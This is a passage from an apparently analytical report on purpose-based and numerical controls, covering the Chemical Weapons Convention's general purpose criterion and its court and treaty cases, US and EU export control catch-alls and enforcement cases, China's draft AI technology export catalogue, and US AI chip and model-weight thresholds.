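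The new entries were soon out of date. In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and doctors in Berlin treated him for nerve agent poisoning. That October the OPCW reported that the substance in his blood resembled two of the entries added in 2019 but was not on any schedule. Because the Convention bans chemical weapons by purpose, this difference affected only which reporting rules applied. Under a pure list, or even a family definition with closed options, it might have put the substance outside the ban.

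### Law enforcement, from a Moscow theatre to Ukrainian trenches

The permitted purposes have caused more legal trouble than the definition of a toxic chemical. Paragraph 9 allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" but does not define law enforcement.

Negotiators knew that tear gas was a problem. Police forces around the world use it, and the United States had long wanted to keep it for some military tasks. UNIDIR describes an order by President Gerald Ford that let American forces use tear gas for purposes such as rescuing people or controlling prisoners of war. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) records the opposing fear that if armies could use irritants in combat, they might develop a new generation of "non-lethal" weapons and create a "grey area" in which nobody could tell these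 from real chemical weapons.

Delegates came close to a solution only in the last week of talks. They defined a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. States may use these agents for policing but not "as a method of warfare". This settled most of the question for armies but left open whether police could use stronger chemicals.

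Participants in Pearson's September 2002 workshop were concerned that work on "non-lethal" chemicals could seriously erode the Convention. A month later, Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into the building before storming it, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia's health minister said the gas was based on a derivative of fentanyl. British government scientists later found traces of two fentanyl-type drugs in samples from survivors. One was remifentanil, the surgical painkiller that an earlier American family ban might have kept out of medicine.

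Russia could argue that freeing hostages was law enforcement, and that the word "including" in paragraph 9 implies that police may use chemicals other than riot control agents. The better argument against it is that the type of chemical must fit the purpose. Nobody can control the dose that each person breathes in a crowded theatre, and the dose that makes a hostage unconscious may be close to the dose that kills. The American commentary's point about nerve gas and prisoners follows the same logic. But no state used the Convention's procedures to challenge Russia, so no official body ruled on the question.

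In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, the members answered part of this question by a vote of 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia voted against. They adopted an understanding that releasing aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision interprets the Convention without amending it, and it covers only aerosols, not other ways of giving somebody a drug. The general purpose criterion had always covered the gas, but whether the exception also covered it depended on the meaning of "law enforcement", which the Convention does not define.

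The use of riot control agents in Ukraine raises an easier legal question. Police may lawfully use CS, the most common tear gas, to disperse a riot, but soldiers may not use it to drive opponents out of a trench. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that laboratories had found CS in a grenade and soil samples from a trench in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, and two further reports in 2025 had similar findings. Use in a front-line trench is strong evidence that the purpose was warfare rather than riot control.

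But Ukraine had asked the OPCW for technical help, not to assign blame, and the reports did not say who had used the grenades. In May 2024 the United States had already accused Russia of using riot control agents as a method of warfare, and of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Chloropicrin is listed in Schedule 3, and farmers now use it to fumigate soil. Russia denies the accusations. As in Syria, the chemistry and the law were fairly clear, and the dispute was over who was responsible.

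### *Bond v. United States*: the definition in a criminal court

The Convention binds states, but it also requires each member to make the same conduct a crime for people and companies. Lawyers expected its definition of a chemical weapon to carry over easily to criminal law. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) printed a draft treaty that would have made developing or using these weapons an international crime for individuals. The draft defined the weapons by the general purpose criterion. The same year, the US Congress passed a statute that closely copied the Convention's definition and made it a federal crime to knowingly possess or use a chemical weapon, punishable by any number of years in prison.

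Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and ordered potassium dichromate online. Over several months from November 2006, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, letterbox and door knob. Both could kill in a large enough dose, but Bond apparently hoped to cause a painful rash. Haynes usually saw the powder and avoided it, but she once burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

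Local police did little, so Haynes turned to the postal service, whose inspectors filmed Bond at the letterbox. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

The prosecutors had a strong case under the wording of the statute, because both substances were toxic chemicals and revenge on a friend is not a peaceful purpose. Bond argued that Congress had no constitutional power to make such a local crime federal, even to carry out a treaty.

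The Supreme Court overturned the chemical weapons convictions in 2014 without deciding that constitutional question. States normally punish ordinary assaults, and Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, applied the rule that courts should not assume Congress meant to take over that role unless it clearly said so. Roberts found no clear statement in this statute. He thought the definition was so broad that its meaning was doubtful, because on the government's reading it would cover a parent who considered killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. He added that nobody would ordinarily call what Bond used a chemical weapon. Pennsylvania could have prosecuted her under its own laws.

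Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought the majority had rewritten a clear statute. He thought her conduct plainly fell within the definition, and that the Court should have held that Congress had no constitutional power to prohibit it. He also complained that people should not have to weigh all the circumstances to find out whether they are committing a serious crime. This objection is close to the void-for-vagueness doctrine. The original text was extremely broad but fairly clear, and the majority's reading made it narrower but less clear.

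Lower courts have since had to decide how far the exception goes. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Todd Fries, an Arizona man who had released chlorine gas in a residential neighbourhood. A cloud that endangers a whole street is easier to call a chemical weapon than powder on a door knob, but the statute does not specify where the line between them falls.

The majority in *Bond* expressly declined to interpret the Convention's scope, so the decision does not weaken the treaty. Part of the reasoning is specific to the United States, because it depends on the division of power between Congress and the states, but the underlying difficulty would arise anywhere. Diplomats could accept a definition that includes vinegar because governments do not accuse each other over trivial cases such as poisoned goldfish, and because a treaty breach leads to negotiations or sanctions. A prosecutor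 can apply the same words literally, and the accused then faces prison. Legislators who copy a broad purpose test into criminal law need to add their own limit, such as a minimum scale of harm, or judges may create one after someone has already been arrested.

### Future-proof, but dependent on intent?

Supporters of the criterion say it keeps up with science, and the cases largely confirm this. It covered Novichok agents long before anyone listed them, and it covered the unlisted substance in Navalny's blood without an amendment. Chemists have gained no legal advantage by designing agents outside the schedules, whereas makers of spice could for years avoid American drug law by changing an ingredient.

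The prohibition has kept up with new chemical agents, but declarations and routine inspections depend on the schedules, which went unchanged for over two decades. A state that invents a new chemical weapon therefore violates the Convention immediately, but routine inspections may not cover the weapon for years.

Critics reply that a rule about purpose is only as good as the proof of intent. This objection is weaker after an attack than before one. Once somebody has dropped chlorine on an apartment building, the purpose is obvious, and investigators focus on who did it, as they would under any other definition. The objection is also weaker for large stocks, because the conditions on type and quantity let inspectors draw conclusions without direct evidence of intent. They could do so if they found three hundred tonnes of chlorine at a small waterworks, or any amount of sarin there.

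It is strongest for small amounts of an unlisted chemical that also has a plausible use. A government laboratory might study a few grams of a new sedative and describe the work as medical research or as preparation for hostage rescues. The quantity would fit either description, inspectors would have no routine reason to visit, and a weapons programme might look much the same from outside until it had succeeded.

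## Export control catch-alls: what the seller knows about the buyer

Under a catch-all control, an exporter needs a licence to sell an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or a government agency has told them, that the item is for a forbidden use or user. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, these controls cover everyday products and depend on purpose. But the purpose is the buyer's, and the buyer may be a stranger abroad with good reason to lie, so the seller's liability depends on what they knew or chose to ignore.

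### Control lists and Iraq's weapons programmes

The Commerce Control List, the main American list of "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses), describes items by their technical features. An exporter finds the entry that matches the product, then checks whether it requires a licence for the destination country. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study of American sales to Iraq by the arms control research group Wisconsin Project, reports that in the 1980s quartz crystals of a grade especially useful for missiles needed a licence, while lower grades did not.

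Over 95 per cent of American exports were not on the control list, according to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official. Officials had realised in the 1970s that other countries could use unlisted goods to build weapons of mass destruction, and they introduced a catch-all for nuclear uses in the early 1980s. The United States removed many items from control as the Cold War ended, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. During the same period, it discovered that Iraq was using simple dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

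President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*, the initiative extended a list of products by seeking worldwide controls on 50 named chemicals. It also required licences for goods of any kind going to a publicly named company, ministry or project "engaged in activities of proliferation concern".

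Iraq's case only partly supports catch-alls, because the US government had approved many of the country's purchases. The Wisconsin Project examined 771 licences that the Commerce Department granted between 1985 and 1990 for exporting $1.5 billion of dual-use goods to Iraq. American intelligence officials knew that some of the buyers were involved in nuclear and missile work. A catch-all would not have stopped those sales, since the exporters had asked for permission and received it.

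### Weapons, armies and supercomputers

The American catch-alls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The oldest cover weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear section, reproduced in Chan Robles' *Title 15*, requires a licence for "any item subject to the EAR" if "you know" that somebody will use it directly or indirectly in certain nuclear activities, but it exempts a group of trusted countries. Similar sections cover missiles and chemical and biological weapons. A related rule restricts what Americans may do to help such programmes, even if no American product is involved.

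Other sections concern military buyers in certain countries, including China and Russia. The definition of a military end user covers the armed forces, the national police, and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses, so it can include a university or private company. BIS names some of these users but warns that its list is incomplete. The rule for Russia applies to every item subject to the regulations, while the China rule combines a list with a catch-all because, for most military users, it applies only to specified types of item.

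In October 2022 BIS added rules about supercomputers and advanced chips. An exporter needs a licence to send certain chips and computers to China if it knows they are for a supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) at high precision within a stated volume. The rule for chip factories is broader, so even an ordinary pump needs a licence if the exporter knows that a Chinese plant will use it to make advanced chips.

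BIS applied the same approach to AI in May 2025. It warned that the rules on weapons and military intelligence could require a licence for chips if the seller knew that the customer would use them to train an AI model for one of those purposes. The requirement depended on the intended use of the model, regardless of its size or ability.

### What counts as knowing

BIS's *Part 772* defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the rule by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

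To help exporters, BIS publishes a list of "red flags". Nilsson's example was an order for a high-performance computer from a small bakery. Others include:

- a customer who will not say what the product is for, or does not understand what it does
- an offer of cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance
- a buyer who refuses routine installation, training or maintenance
- a freight company named as the final destination

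If there are no red flags, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer says. If there are any, it must resolve them, refuse the sale or apply for a licence.

It is unclear how likely something must be to count as a "high probability." BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and asking what a reasonable person would have known. The change would have made the required likelihood clearer, but it could have caught people who were merely careless. BIS kept the old wording. In a case against Unisol, which had sold cameras, BIS inferred knowledge from another company's notification. Its charging letter did not say whether anybody at Unisol had read the notification.

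To convict an exporter, prosecutors must show that it acted willfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog. For a civil penalty, awareness of a high probability can be enough, which is a lower standard than the actual knowledge that *McFadden* requires for drug analogues.

An exporter in doubt can apply for a licence before shipping and get an answer, which a seller of XLR-11 could not do. This makes the standard's vagueness seem less unfair. But applying takes time and may lose the exporter the sale, and it requires a government office with enough staff and intelligence to know more about the buyer than the seller does.

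### The European Union's version

Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, covers unlisted dual-use items for use in weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods exported without permission. It has no equivalent of the American rules on supercomputers and chip factories.

The exporter's duty is also different. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that an item may be intended for one of these uses. If the exporter is "aware" of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The phrase "high probability" does not appear in the article, but member states may extend the duty to exporters with "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. Two companies with the same suspicion about the same buyer may therefore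 have different duties if they export from different member states.

The European procedure leaves less of the legal judgement to the seller, who has to report a fact and wait for a decision. Its weakness is that it still depends on the seller to come forward, and each national authority makes its own decision.

### "Is informed" letters

When the American catch-alls began, exporters complained that they did not know which buyers worried the government. BIS responded with the "is informed" process. Under it, BIS can tell a company that a particular sale, or all sales of a particular product to certain places, will need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of forbidden use. The notice may go to one company alone, and it may be oral, with a written version to follow within two working days. After that the company can no longer claim ignorance, and BIS does not need to prove what the company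 would have known without the notice.

On 26 August 2022 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, learned that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips with roughly the A100's performance, so the company could not avoid it by changing a model number. BIS said it was concerned about military use. AMD received a similar notice affecting its MI250 chip. Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter were at risk.

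BIS published a general rule six weeks later, on 7 October. Until then, the letters stopped shipments that buyers might have rushed to complete if the agency had announced its plans and invited comments. Even the DEA's emergency orders on fentanyl variants took much longer.

This speed disadvantages everyone who does not receive a letter. The public learned about these two letters because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that must tell investors about major risks. A private company might have said nothing. Until the general rule appeared, a third company that had not received a letter could have sold an equally powerful chip, unless another control applied. A recipient can apply for a licence or ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, but it cannot easily get an independent body to examine whether the risk was real.

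BIS can send and withdraw these letters quickly. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers of chip design software, including Cadence and Synopsys, that they needed licences for sales to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the US and China reached a trade truce. It is hard to see why the software would have been a serious military risk in May but not in July. Such letters suit an emergency, but they are poor evidence of a settled rule unless BIS soon publishes its reasons and applies the same limit to everyone.

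### Cadence and the customer with two names

Weeks after BIS lifted that restriction, Cadence agreed to plead guilty over much older sales. The buyer was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which trains officers and builds supercomputers. BIS had put NUDT on its Entity List in February 2015 because it believed that NUDT's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Exporters need a licence to sell to buyers on this list, even for many otherwise unrestricted products.

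Cadence kept supplying hardware, software and chip designs through a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC). The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes CSCC as an alias for NUDT. BIS (2025) valued the exports to CSCC at $45.3 million.

There was plenty of evidence that Cadence knew who its customer was. On the day BIS listed NUDT, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff to say that sales would need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees also installed equipment on the university's campus. In 2020 Cadence stopped selling to CSCC because of its link to NUDT, but then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip company that some Cadence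 employees understood to be effectively the same customer.

The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and the civil penalty to $95 million. After each agency credited payments to the other, Cadence owed just over $140 million, about three times the value of its sales to CSCC. Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues emphasise in a law firm's commentary, *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, that the case centred on intentional misconduct by a few employees of a Chinese subsidiary. Some of them hid the customer's identity from compliance staff. But they also earned commission on sales, and the company as a whole had the information it needed to stop selling.

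The Entity List made this case easier to prove because BIS had to show that Cadence knew, or had reason to know, who the customer was, but not what any particular piece of software would do in a weapons programme.

### Assembly in Korea and addresses in Hong Kong

For Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, the shipping route mattered more than the customer's name. BIS put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that Applied Materials then shipped ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and on to SMIC without licences. It made 56 such shipments in 2021 and 2022, worth about $126 million.

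Applied Materials knew who the buyer was. It argued that the sales were lawful because assembly in Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment. BIS replied that the equipment was still under American control and treated the sales as violations (Hoodline 2026). In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which BIS (2026) called its second-highest penalty. The amount was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. Seagate, the disk drive maker, received a larger penalty of $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei (Export Compliance Daily 2025).

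A seller who honestly believes a false story does not have the required knowledge. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, used a New Jersey broker to order 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer. These fast electrical switches are used in hospital machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also help detonate nuclear weapons. Karni said they were for a hospital in Soweto. A hospital would normally order about half a dozen, so the quantity was a warning sign, as an unexplained stock of chemicals would be under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Exporters needed a licence to send the switches to Pakistan but not to South Africa. The manufacturer cooperated with federal agents, who followed a disabled batch through South Africa to Pakistan. Karni pleaded guilty and in 2005 received three years in prison.

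Moving goods through a third country in this way is called transshipment. It is harder to detect when the middleman is a newly registered company with no history. BIS can list a shell company, but its owners can register another. In June 2024 the agency therefore added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, so that the licence requirement would apply to other companies using them. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies published a list of "common high priority" items that Russia sought for its weapons. Exporters of those items are supposed to be wary of buyers founded after the invasion began.

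Both measures bring lists back into a system that legislators designed to work without them. Honest exporters can check orders against lists of buyers, addresses and risky goods, but smugglers can read the same lists and stop using the names and addresses on them. The knowledge rule still applies to sales to an unlisted shell company, but only if the government can show what the seller knew about the company.

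### Why courts rarely test the rules

American judges have said much less about catch-alls than about drug analogues. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency has clearly exceeded its powers. Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made that second argument after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the listing, because Esquel had not shown that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers.

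Most penalty cases also end in settlements. A company that exports technology will need future licences from BIS, and the agency can cut off its exports altogether, so fighting a charge may cost more than settling. In the Applied Materials case, BIS wrote the rule, interpreted it and negotiated the penalty, and no court decided whether the company was right about assembly in Korea.

When export cases do reach criminal courts, judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. In *United States v. Lachman* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the export term "specially designed" was unconstitutionally vague. The case concerned the wording of a list entry, so the court did not decide how much suspicion counts as knowledge under a catch-all. For that, exporters have to rely on the agency's guidance and on settlements, whose wording both sides had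 reasons other than legal accuracy to accept.

### China's draft list of AI technologies

China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. Exporters could not sell a prohibited technology abroad, and would need a licence to sell a restricted one.

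China already has a catch-all. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers unlisted items if the exporter knows, should know or has been told that they may endanger national security or help make weapons of mass destruction. The new draft mostly uses other techniques. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, a magazine article, it would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

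- training used at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it)
- its ability ranks among the top ten in the world

One alternative can catch a model that another misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size limit, but Rong places it in the top ten. However, a ranking depends on the tests chosen, and an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones.

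For agents, the draft measures performance at particular tasks. One of several alternative tests is whether an agent can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. Yuyuan Tantian's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, explains that a normally restricted agent technology becomes prohibited if it is specially or mainly for use in defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. A model trained on what China classes as "core data" would be prohibited whatever its size.

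Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quote the commerce ministry's view that the central question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Under the draft, installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export, but letting the customer use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. This protects the technology but does not prevent misuse, since a customer may not need a copy of a model to do harm with it.

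The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). A company might find it easier to publish a restricted model for everyone than to license it privately to one foreign buyer. These rules would suit a policy of supporting open-source development while keeping control of valuable unpublished technology, but they are less suited to keeping dangerous abilities from hostile users, which is one of the ministry's stated aims. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the ministry's concern about systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

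The ministries invited comments until 15 November but introduced a temporary registration duty immediately. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before transferring a listed technology, licensing it abroad or letting a foreign party take control of its owner. The last condition covers acquisitions, which a rule about shipments would miss. Rong connects the draft to Manus, an agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators then ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The announcement also lets the commerce ministry require registration in other cases by notice, a power similar to the American "is informed" letter.

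Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that two leading AI companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If the report is accurate, registration has so far given the government information without stopping these two companies from sending their technology abroad.

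## Limits on AI chips and model weights: banning by number

An exporter can usually tell from a data sheet whether an AI chip needs an American licence for export to China, because the test is a technical threshold and does not depend on what the buyer wants the chip for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first version in October 2022. Nvidia soon offered chips that fell just below the threshold, and BIS has been revising the controls ever since.

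### Two limits in October 2022

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of these limits:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory.
- Its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800.

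Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to represent each number it works on. Chips usually process short numbers faster, so one that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers might manage 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying the trillions of operations a second by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases. BIS later named this product "total processing performance". Connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

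BIS reviewed most of these applications under a "presumption of denial", which made the licence requirement close to a ban.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia rated its A100 chip at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, slightly above the processing limit, and the chip's connection speed was exactly at the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second. The licence requirement applied only to chips that reached both limits, so reducing the connection speed was enough to avoid it.

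The H800 was a similar version of the much stronger H100. It had more than three times the processing performance the rule allowed for a chip with fast connections, but *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts its connection speed at only 300 gigabytes a second. CSIS classes both chips as "legal circumvention" and discusses smuggling separately.

The slower connections made large training runs less efficient, but engineers could partly compensate with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, according to CSIS (2025), and reportedly trained an earlier model on A100s stockpiled before the controls began.

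### Performance density and the October 2023 rewrite

A year after the first rule, BIS concluded that some chips outside it could train AI models almost as well as those it covered. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the connection limit. The new rule put a data-centre chip in the most restricted group if it met either of two conditions:

- a total processing performance of at least 4,800
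- a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A800 met the first condition because its total processing performance was still 4,992. It also met the second because its area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.04.

BIS added density so that buyers could not replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the A800's design in half, each half would have scored 2,496, well under 4,800, and a customer could have bought twice as many. But the 2023 rule would still have covered each half, because performance and area would both have halved, leaving the density at 6.04. A maker could not lower the density by attaching cheap, older silicon either, because the formula counts only the area made with more advanced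 transistors.

A second group covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips. Exporters could send these to China if they notified BIS 25 days in advance and it did not object. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt below 4,800 if nobody had "designed or marketed" them for data centres, so this numerical rule depended partly on how a company described its product. The Illinois village in *Hoffman Estates* had used almost the same phrase as "designed or marketed" for drug paraphernalia.

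The numbers also needed careful definition. Companies had told BIS that the 2022 score could be calculated in several ways. The original wording used the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation, so a chip that multiplied 16-bit numbers and recorded 32-bit results could arguably have scored twice as high. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

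BIS also dropped a small catch-all from the 2022 rule that had covered items "identified elsewhere" on the control list if they matched the restricted chips' performance. Exporters complained that the catch-all was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, and BIS replaced it with specific additions to nine entries on the list.

To stop buyers moving chips through third countries, BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens more destinations, though it expected to approve most sales there to companies without a Chinese parent. It began to require a licence when an exporter knew that a chip was going to a company headquartered in China, or whose parent was headquartered there, even if the chip was being delivered elsewhere. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad.

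### The H20, then the H200

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance was 2,368. Its density was about 2.9. It would have fallen into the group that required notification if its total processing performance had reached 2,400 or its density had reached 3.2.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Licence needed under the 2022 limits? | In the most restricted group under the 2023 limits? |
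|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| Half an A800 (imaginary) | 2,496 | 400 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.91 | No | No |

Since the new rule no longer limited connection speed, Nvidia could give the H20 faster connections than the A100 had. It also gave the chip very fast memory, which the rule did not limit. Fast memory helps more with running a finished model than with training one. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for an H100 in training but a good chip for running models for customers.

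In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned Nvidia against redesigning chips around a "cut line". If a new version enabled China to do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as CSIS reports. But BIS took about a year to restrict the A800 after it went on sale, and more than a year to restrict the H20.

BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 with an "is informed" notice to Nvidia. The notice also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. By July the government had reversed its decision and promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the licensed sales.

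In December 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score.

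BIS allowed this without raising the limit. From 15 January 2026, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Exporters had to certify that there was enough supply for American customers, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. Exporters also had to confirm that no banned user would get access, even remotely or after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

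These decisions show a limitation of thresholds in licensing law. The 4,800 figure determined which exporters had to apply, but officials could change how they decided applications without changing the figure. A statute that prohibited chips above that number outright would not have given them this discretion.

### Renting the chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time in a data centre in another country and sending its instructions over the internet. BIS knew about this in October 2023, when it asked cloud companies for comments on possible rules, but it took another three years to write a general rule.

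On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies still needed licences to buy advanced chips, wherever they were, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The requirement dated from 2023, but some exporters may have thought it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing parts of a later rule. Quartz (2026) reports that the concern was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get advanced chips. The guidance did not cover a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese developer.

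The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. Power is significant if the combined total processing performance exceeds 12 million. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, a small fraction of the chips in a large modern data centre.

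The rule combines a number with a catch-all because the number measures how much computing power the customers get, while the seller's liability depends on what it knows about them. The rule also applies to a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after the original sale, even if its current owner had no part in that sale. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

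An operator might try to split its chips among several sites so that each stays below 12 million. BIS anticipated this and counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. Chips at sites that are not networked this way would not count together, but they would be much less useful for training one large model. A business that runs finished models would lose less by splitting its chips, since each site can serve its own customers, so it could probably avoid the rule more easily.

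The new rule also requires licences for sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Sales to American companies operating in those countries are exempt, but exporters must report them.

In its announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS calls these commercially available processors "super intelligence (SI) chips". Such loose official usage could affect how courts read a ban on superintelligence. BIS also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that an outside expert had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

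Congress may go further. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the technology company Introl, reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would bring remote access itself under export control law, whereas the November rule regulates it only indirectly, through the sale or transfer of the chips. Morrison Foerster consider some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable, and a clear statute would leave less room for that argument. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would address smuggling by requiring exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

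In early December 2026, Congress was considering adding stricter export controls on AI chips to its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### The control on model weights

Limits on chips do not stop anyone from copying a finished model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to close this gap with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule contained the first export controls on AI models, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025).

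Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the rule covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. One A100 chip running at full speed would take over 10,000 years to perform that many operations, so a developer would need at least 10,000 of them to finish in a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

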